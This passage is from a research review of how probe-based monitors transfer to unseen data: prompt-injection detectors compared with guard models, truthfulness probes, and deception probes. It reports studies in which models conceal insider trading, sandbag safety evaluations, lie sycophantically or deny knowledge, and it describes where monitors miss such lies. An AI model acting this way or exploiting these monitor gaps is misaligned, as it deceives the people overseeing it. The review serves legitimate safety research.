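Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) are on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, lowering the cutoff to 0.3 reduces the share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

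Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts are active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so a researcher might have suspected them anyway. The other six are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and look like real signs of an attack. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

However, low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. And if two features are often active together, logistic regression can move weight from one to the other with little effect on its predictions. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones and does not claim that the shortcuts cause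 the gap. The analysis covers the probe on autoencoder features, whose pooled LODO AUROC was 0.838, not the stronger probe on raw activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also tests harmfulness probes on unseen datasets and looks for the word-level cues they rely on.

### Attempts to close the gap

A probe could avoid dataset shortcuts if it could not tell the datasets apart. A classifier trained on the autoencoder features identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, against about 6% for guessing, and accuracy was almost as high with raw activations. Fomin therefore found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset and removed them before training the probe. Average LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy on some individual datasets changed much more. For example, it rose by 21.4 points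 on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

Fomin takes this as evidence that information about the dataset and about malice partly overlaps in the model. The benchmark's design would produce some overlap anyway, because most of its datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign. Directions that separate the datasets therefore also tend to separate attacks from harmless prompts, and removing them removes some of the information the probe uses.

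None of the other six remedies did much better:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, points |
| --- | --- |
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

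Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap on Llama-3.1-8B, but that gap is in AUROC. The average accuracy gap on the six datasets with official test splits is 14 points, which makes the remedies look even weaker. The first remedy was also unstable across random seeds, and Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. Still, the result agrees with what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on image collections.

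Holding out whole attack categories lowered average accuracy by only 2.6 points more than LODO did. The largest drop was on AdvBench and HarmBench, the two similar sets of direct harmful requests. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on indirect injections, so training on other datasets in the same category had hardly helped the probes transfer to these attacks. Accuracy on LLMail even rose by 9.9 points when the other two sets of indirect injections were also left out.

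### Other properties

The drop also occurs with data other than malicious prompts. When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan held out whole collections of learners' essays, their proficiency probes lost most of their advantage over a baseline that uses only essay length, sentence length and word length. The probes' agreement with human ratings was 0.141 higher than the baseline's on the random split, but only 0.043 higher on held-out collections.

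In some studies a held-out-dataset test is impossible. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a single dataset, so holding out a dataset would leave the probe with no training examples of that type. A second probe, trained to identify the dataset, also scored 100%. After the researchers removed linear information about the dataset and the answer format from the activations, both probes fell to chance. Because the dataset and the type of reasoning were the same label, removing one was bound to remove the other. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model represents types of reasoning, and the paper goes too far in concluding that format explains the whole result.

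Random splits can also make a probe look worse than it is. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split often puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gives it the first member's label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance, and rose to 56% when the split kept each pair together.

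Sometimes the split hardly matters. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives language models long sequences generated by random processes with hidden states, then tests how well probes recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.986 on a random split and 0.976 on sequences absent from training. But each held-out sequence came from the same process as the training sequences, so the test is closer to new examples from a familiar dataset than to a new dataset. Even so, for one slowly changing process on one model, R² fell from 0.88 on the random split to 0.74 on held-out sequences, because a random split places test positions next to nearly identical training positions.

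### Comparison with text-reading guard models

A probe that loses accuracy on new datasets might still be the best detector available. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe under LODO with three detectors that read the prompt as text: Meta's classifiers Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false-alarm rate on the all-benign datasets matched that of the other detector. The other columns give the percentage of attacks caught.

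| False-positive rate | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

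At false-positive rates of 3% and 4.4%, the probe is ahead on everything except direct harmful requests, but at 0.4% it is behind Prompt Guard 2 on everything except those requests. Fomin writes in the summary that probes lead all three rivals on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates, but at 0.4% Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them and the probe 20.5%. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would get 30,000 false alarms at 3% and 4,000 at 0.4%. The probe's one clear advantage is that it can monitor agents that call tools, whose prompts neither Meta classifier can process. At 4.4%, it caught 94.5% of attacks on these agents, compared with 21.5% for the judge.

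The judge's results depend heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The strongest usable version caught 46.0% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at about the same false-positive rate. The probe therefore still beats the judge on indirect injections, but by much less than in the table.

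The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because Fomin set its thresholds using scores from the held-out benign datasets. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for four chat models and set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of instructions. When the probes were tested on prompts from real users instead, the rate was between 12% and 26%. Part of the reason is that the probes had been trained on other prompts from the same curated set, so the prompts used to set the threshold received unusually low scores. The random-split problem can therefore affect the threshold as well as the test score.

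Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on real users' prompts, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate. On attack families absent from training, the probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95, but they caught only 19% to 42% of attacks on average. They caught no attacks from one family on any of the four models.

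## Truthfulness probes on unseen topics, negations and tasks

LODO involves training a probe on every group but one. Researchers who study truthfulness more often train on a single group and test on each of the others. The scores form a transfer matrix, in which row i, column j holds the AUROC or accuracy of a probe trained on group i and tested on group j. The diagonal holds the ordinary scores on new examples from the training group. Like the comparisons in WILDS, these diagonal scores help to distinguish a hard group from a failed transfer, because a hard group also has a low score on the diagonal. Seven datasets give 42 off-diagonal entries, but there are still only seven groups.

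These matrices are the main evidence in a dispute about how language models represent truth. The universal view is that one direction separates true from false on every subject, while the task-specific view is that each kind of task has its own direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has directions of both kinds, along with others that work for only some subjects.

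### Early failures

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no true/false labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. The experiments used LLaMA 30b and are described in the short version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%.

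A negated statement keeps almost all the words of the affirmative one but has the opposite label. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. A probe that responds only to whether the city and country match will label every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

Probes also failed to transfer between datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result for eight models, in which probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets.

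Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets at once, from 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets belong to three other kinds: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. The table gives average accuracy on those eight datasets as the training data become more similar to them.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
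| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Plus other datasets from the same task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Adding other datasets from the same task to the training data hardly helped, but adding the test dataset itself raised the accuracy of logistic regression by nearly eight points, so much of what that probe learned was specific to the dataset. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

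The 70% figure may itself be slightly inflated. Many of the datasets originally contained only correct answers, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones for most of these. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style, and testing on held-out tasks would not reveal this because GPT-4 wrote wrong answers for both training and test tasks.

The 2024 post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a more favourable result. It describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, covering 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that the best probe trained on the test dataset could reach. That is an easy threshold to reach on hard datasets. If the best probe is 62% accurate, flipping a coin recovers 81% of its accuracy. In the transfer matrix, the datasets also clustered by the three papers that had introduced them,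 each of which used its own prompt format. Format can matter more than subject, so perfect transfer between subjects may prove little. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), discussed below, measures what wording alone can achieve. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every transfer between geography, science and history, but all three used one template, and the paper notes that holding out the format would be a stricter test.

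### Negation, model and layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the negation failure comes from the language model, not the probe. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts, so only the syntax was new.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
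| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Any AUROC above 0.5 counts as a success here, which is a low bar. A probe with an even chance of passing on each topic would pass on at least four of the six about a third of the time. The results at the two ends of the table are more informative, and they suggest that stronger models represent truth more consistently across negation.

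Another possible explanation is the layer at which the probe is trained. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements well.

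To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues use a decomposition from a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues. One component, g, separates true from false in the same direction whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other, p, reverses direction when the sentence is negated. The average difference between true and false activations is then proportional to g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe fitted to affirmative statements has w = g + p, so the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

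(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

Whenever p is longer than g, the gap is negative and the ranking tends to invert. At layer 7, p explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16, g explained more than p. The formula predicts inversion in the early layers, roughly chance performance around layer 12 and good transfer later. It is only approximate for the probes of Poulis and colleagues, which were fitted by logistic regression, but it matches their results in the early and late layers.

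Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the two components were about equal in the instruct model. Its four passes out of six may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than the model. Bao and colleagues picked each layer by how well true and false statements separated relative to the spread within each class, but the layer with the best separation is not necessarily the one where probes transfer best.

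A probe's transfer score also needs comparison with the score of a classifier that uses only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* provides this baseline for several of Marks and Tegmark's results, testing the classifier on the same new dataset as the probe. A classifier trained on "x is larger than y" was 0% accurate on "x is smaller than y", probably because a large first number makes the first kind of statement more likely to be true and the second kind less likely. Marks and Tegmark's probe was 7% accurate on that transfer in LLaMA-2-13B and 55% in LLaMA-2-70B, so wording alone could explain why the smaller model's result was inverted. Their transfer from affirmative and negated statements about cities to negated statements about Spanish translations is much stronger evidence, because the wording classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96% and 99%.

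### From one task to another

Azizian and colleagues make the strongest case for the task-specific view. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B questions from seven datasets, used another language model to judge whether each answer was correct, and trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict the verdict. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or mathematics questions. When they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh (LODO), performance fell substantially on every dataset. A more complex design with 16 small neural networks did no better.

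Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' directions and found that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They call these pairs near-orthogonal, which is a stretch for values close to 0.5. The activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that size would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. When each probe was forced to use only a few entries, most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of those entries. This low overlap is weak evidence that the information differs, because several entries may carry similar information and a sparse probe can pick any of them.

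Predicting whether a model's own answer is correct differs from classifying statements that someone else wrote. A model may give a wrong answer because it has the fact wrong, and then its internal state may not represent the answer as false. This may partly explain why Bao and colleagues got better results with probes trained on simple statements. On MMLU, a set of exam questions paired with right and wrong answers, these probes generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bao and colleagues also used one of these probes to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Accuracy was 55.3% overall and 64.1% on the 80.3% of answers that the probe accepted. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it was useful but far from reliable.

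Probes also transfer less well to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues built tasks about which cities are in which countries, with increasing numbers of steps. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. Two-city lists don't require counting, since the model can check each city separately, and performance dropped as soon as a third city was added. But longer lists also make longer sentences, so the tests don't fully separate difficulty from length.

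A small change of prompt had a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions found with the question were almost orthogonal to those found without it in some layers, and the original probes lost much of their accuracy at certain layers. Directions found with differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another. Adding the question also improved transfer in some cases. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC on simple facts of 0.96 without the question and 1.00 with it.

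Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by changing the labels in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. An ordinary probe that predicts whether an answer is correct can use the answer's length or style as a shortcut. The researchers appended the word "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so nothing about the answer alone could predict the label. All the training data came from TriviaQA. The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary labels, then the balanced ones.

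| Model | New TriviaQA questions | HaluEval | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 |

On Gemma and Llama, balancing the labels made the probe slightly worse on TriviaQA but better on both new datasets, as expected if balancing removed a shortcut. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

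Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal, because their neural network beat linear probes. But the balanced label depends on whether the appended word matches the answer's correctness, and a linear probe, unlike a neural network, cannot compute that match from separate representations of the two facts. The labels may therefore have put linear probes at a disadvantage even if correctness itself is represented along a single direction.

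### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a fictional truth. For each type, they trained a logistic-regression probe on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the model's reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. The definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

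Four of the five datasets share a prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote both their true claims and the false versions. The ethical dataset has a different source and format, so transfer to and from it is the most convincing. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method by average transfer score on these same datasets, which somewhat inflates the scores.

They then tested two further datasets. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user who claimed expertise had suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labelled true statements as the lies because these broke the user's expectation. Probes trained on the five truth types had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both datasets.

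The second result is hard to explain simply. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 because the labels are reversed, and one that tracked compliance with the user's expectation would score near 1. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so its predictions were partly inverted.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, including three earlier datasets of deliberate deception, and it did well on every domain. They take this as proof that the model has domain-general truth directions, which the single-domain probes failed to find.

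They also offer a better way to compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity was close to zero for most pairs of domains, even for definitional and empirical truth, whose probes transferred almost perfectly. Two probes can differ greatly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and those differences lower the cosine without affecting the scores. The alternative weights each direction by its variation in the test data:

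cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, and w_B is the direction fitted to the test domain. This measure predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity, which weakens the argument from near-orthogonal directions. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B ranks that data almost perfectly, a probe that correlates with it must rank the data well too. The measure also can't predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because fitting w_B requires labels.

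### What a failed transfer leaves open

A probe can fail on a new domain even when one direction separates true from false in both domains. Many directions can separate them in the training domain, and the fitting method returns only one. Suppose activations have two entries, and every statement in a domain falls at one of two points.

| | True statements | False statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain A | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
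| Domain B | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

The first entry tracks truth in both domains. The second varies more, but its relation to truth reverses between the domains, as the polarity component's does in negated statements. The next table gives the scores of true and false statements along three directions.

| Direction | Domain A: true, false | Domain B: true, false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3), difference of means on A | 10, −10 | −8, 8 |
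| (1, −3), difference of means on B | −8, 8 | 10, −10 |
| (1, 0), difference of means on both | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Each single-domain probe has an AUROC of 1 on its own domain and 0 on the other. The cosine similarity of the two directions is −0.8. The direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements in both domains, although anyone who looked only at the transfer matrix and the cosine would conclude that the domains represent truth in conflicting ways. Half of all directions in the plane score true statements higher than false ones in domain A, and only about a fifth of those also do so in domain B.

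Real activations have thousands of entries, which leaves far more room for directions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. To illustrate, Bhandari and colleagues retrained a probe on Gemma-2-2b using only the 64 directions that captured most of the TriviaQA training activations. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.72 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.58 on PopQA, where it lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The discarded directions held information that made little difference on TriviaQA but was important for transfer to PopQA.

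A failed transfer still counts against using that probe on the new domain. It also shows that the fitting method did not isolate the shared direction, if there is one.

### What joint training leaves open

Ying and colleagues' all-domain probe faces the opposite objection. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, so every domain in the test also appeared in training. A probe can pass that test by combining directions that have nothing to do with one another. Suppose truth lies along a different entry in each of three domains:

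| | True statements | False statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain A | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Domain B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Domain C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The direction (1, 1, 1) classifies all three domains perfectly. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what a probe can decode, so by their definition this direction is domain-general. But training on A and B alone gives (1, 1, 0), which scores every statement in C at 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. If the domains shared an entry for truth, as in the two-dimensional example, a probe trained on A and B could also classify C. Leaving out each domain in turn can therefore distinguish these two cases, but training on all three cannot.

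Ying and colleagues do not report retraining the all-domain probe with each domain left out in turn. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector, and they suggest that universal directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. Azizian and colleagues found a sign of this in their data, where adding up the weights of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

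Studies that hold out groups of data have mixed results. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one had AUROCs 23 to 42 points higher than probes trained on TruthfulQA alone. This range covers the three models and two test datasets for which the paper reports separate figures. Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on unseen tasks by 15 to 20 points by training on 41 datasets instead of one. These gains would be hard to explain if every dataset had an unrelated direction, so the directions are probably not purely task-specific.

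But neither result supports relying on a probe in a new domain. Liu and colleagues' logistic-regression probe still scored ten points lower than one trained on data from the test datasets, and their test covered only three unseen kinds of task. In Azizian and colleagues' LODO test, probes with their default thresholds accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct, but only 52% of right answers. They tried to cap the share of wrong answers accepted at 30% with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled calibration data. A version designed for multiple tasks lowered that share to an average of 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of right answers.

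## Deception probes on unseen kinds of lie

Safety researchers most want to detect lies for which they have few or no real examples, such as a capable model's denial that it is pursuing a goal of its own. They therefore train deception probes on lies that are easy to produce and test them on other kinds. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) took this approach with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, using two simple training sets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains replies from role-play scenarios.

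In the first set, the model's reply is the same factual statement in both versions, and only the instruction before it differs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reuses this method. In its example, the statement "The blue whale is the…" follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe is applied to every token of the statement except the last five, so its input doesn't reveal whether the statement turns out to be true. It can only distinguish the two versions by how the instruction changed the activations.

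The test scenarios were more realistic. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceeded. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

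The 1% false-alarm rate applies to chat unrelated to deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own study, notes that the probe fires far less on such chat and may therefore partly detect text about deception. If so, honest replies in an insider-trading scenario could raise false alarms much more than 1% of the time. The probe also flagged some honest confessions of earlier lies. A variant that appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" separated deceptive replies from control replies almost perfectly.

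### Correcting the threshold

Cooney and colleagues found a drop in recall to 73.2%, which came from a mismatch between the published method and the released code. The method averages the probe's token scores over each reply, then sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores.

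Pooling tokens across replies can set the threshold too low if short replies tend to score highest. Suppose the harmless data contain 980 replies of 200 tokens each, with every token scoring below 1, and 20 replies of five tokens each, with average scores spread evenly between 2 and 4. The short replies supply only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile is below 1. All 20 short replies, or 2% of the total, then raise false alarms. A threshold of about 3 would give the intended rate of 1%.

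The corrected recall applies only to the role-playing test set, and the AUROC figures don't change. Cooney and colleagues add that the original researchers had found the threshold unstable, with small changes such as using a different layer causing large changes in recall.

Cooney and colleagues ran a harder test, using a lie unlike anything in the training pairs. They told Qwen 3.5 27B the user's gender in its instructions and had it deny knowing. Their version of the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on a varied set of lies about trivia, but 0.68 on these denials. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, was 0.50, which is chance. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 on the same denials. It is trained on lies about which country a city is in, but it reads activations at the model's yes/no answer to a follow-up question about whether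 it lied. Lies about cities are no more similar to the denials than the Apollo probe's training data is, so the follow-up question probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the original method by naming a specific kind of deception in the training instructions. They took 16 kinds, including bluffs, evasions and white lies, from a 1991 book published by the US National Academies, and trained a probe for each on Gemma 2 9B. Five of the ten test datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

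| Probe | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on part of the test dataset | at least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The third row is an upper limit, because choosing the best probe for a dataset requires labelled lies from that dataset. Some of the gain is also luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the 16 probes on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time. The second row isn't fully held out, since the validation examples came from three of the ten test datasets.

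Knowing the kind of lie in advance helps somewhat. On artificial datasets made for each of the 16 kinds, the matching probe ranked in the top three for eight kinds, where chance would give three, and it beat the generic probe on 12. But someone operating a monitor usually doesn't know what kind of lie to expect. Running all 16 probes and flagging a reply whenever any of them does would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 15% if their errors were independent. The true rate would be lower because the probes don't measure 16 separate signals. Many give similar scores, and the scores of six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlate with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

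On one MASK dataset, the generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The best of the 16 probes for this dataset reached 0.697, which is still poor.

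They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the set of training facts explained 2.5%. A tester who held out only topics, such as facts about animals, would therefore learn little about how the probe handles a new kind of lie.

Training on more varied instructions doesn't reliably improve a single probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from Natarajan's study, its median balanced accuracy across more than 30 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on ten models, by up to 8 points, and fell on 19, by up to 13.

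### Finding the directions that transfer

The last row of the table shows that a probe can detect each kind of lie from the activations when it has been trained on examples of that kind. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether a probe could detect one kind of lie when its weights were fitted only to another. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained on role-play lies from the Apollo study and tested on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset.

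They first computed the principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. They then added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind of lie. The probe's weights still came from the role-play data alone. With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched one trained on the new kind of lie.

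The search needs labels from the test domain, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't. For each of the first 100 components, a language model was given the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the component, and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | Components rated by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
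| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The rated components closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. The other insider-trading dataset started at 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

These results show that the problem in the earlier two-dimensional example, where a probe fitted to one domain missed a direction that worked in both, also occurs in real data. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Components chosen for their weight in a probe trained on sandbagging did worse than chance on sandbagging when their weights were fitted to role-play data instead. A component can thus separate honest from deceptive replies in both domains, but with higher values indicating deception in one and honesty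 in the other.

The study covers one small model and one training set, and a sandbagging detector with an AUROC of 0.662 has little practical use. Still, the study shows that a probe can fail to transfer because of how it was fitted, even when the activations would support a better one.

### Training on half of the lie types

Probes may also transfer poorly because their training sets are too narrow or too artificial. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings. Most of the lies were on-policy, meaning the models wrote them. In some settings, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In another, it picks a losing chess move because its instructions include a threat to shut it down if its rating gets too high.

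Hopkins and colleagues detected lies with fine-tuned models rather than probes. They trained Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. Each run trained a small set of added weights on about 5,000 examples. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie seen in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on unseen types, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap.

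The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. Training on false denials of an ability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, and training on one form of sycophancy helped them detect another. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lie types almost always missed sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

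The labels were also unreliable. A GPT-5 judge changed about 25% of the original ones. Consistent errors explain the low scores on unseen types better than random errors, which would have lowered the scores on seen types too, and those reached 0.95. If many examples labelled as sycophantic lies are really cases where the model was unsure and went along with the user, the detector can learn to recognise agreement. It will then match the labels on new sycophancy examples and fail on sandbagging.

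The model may also be unable to report why it gave an answer. In one setting, stars mark the supposedly correct options, and the model chooses an option with a misplaced star but gives other reasons for its choice. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. If so, fine-tuning can't teach the model to report that influence.

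### Training on 28 families of falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI had much more success with a broad training set. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. The probes are meant to detect statements that contradict something established earlier in the conversation.

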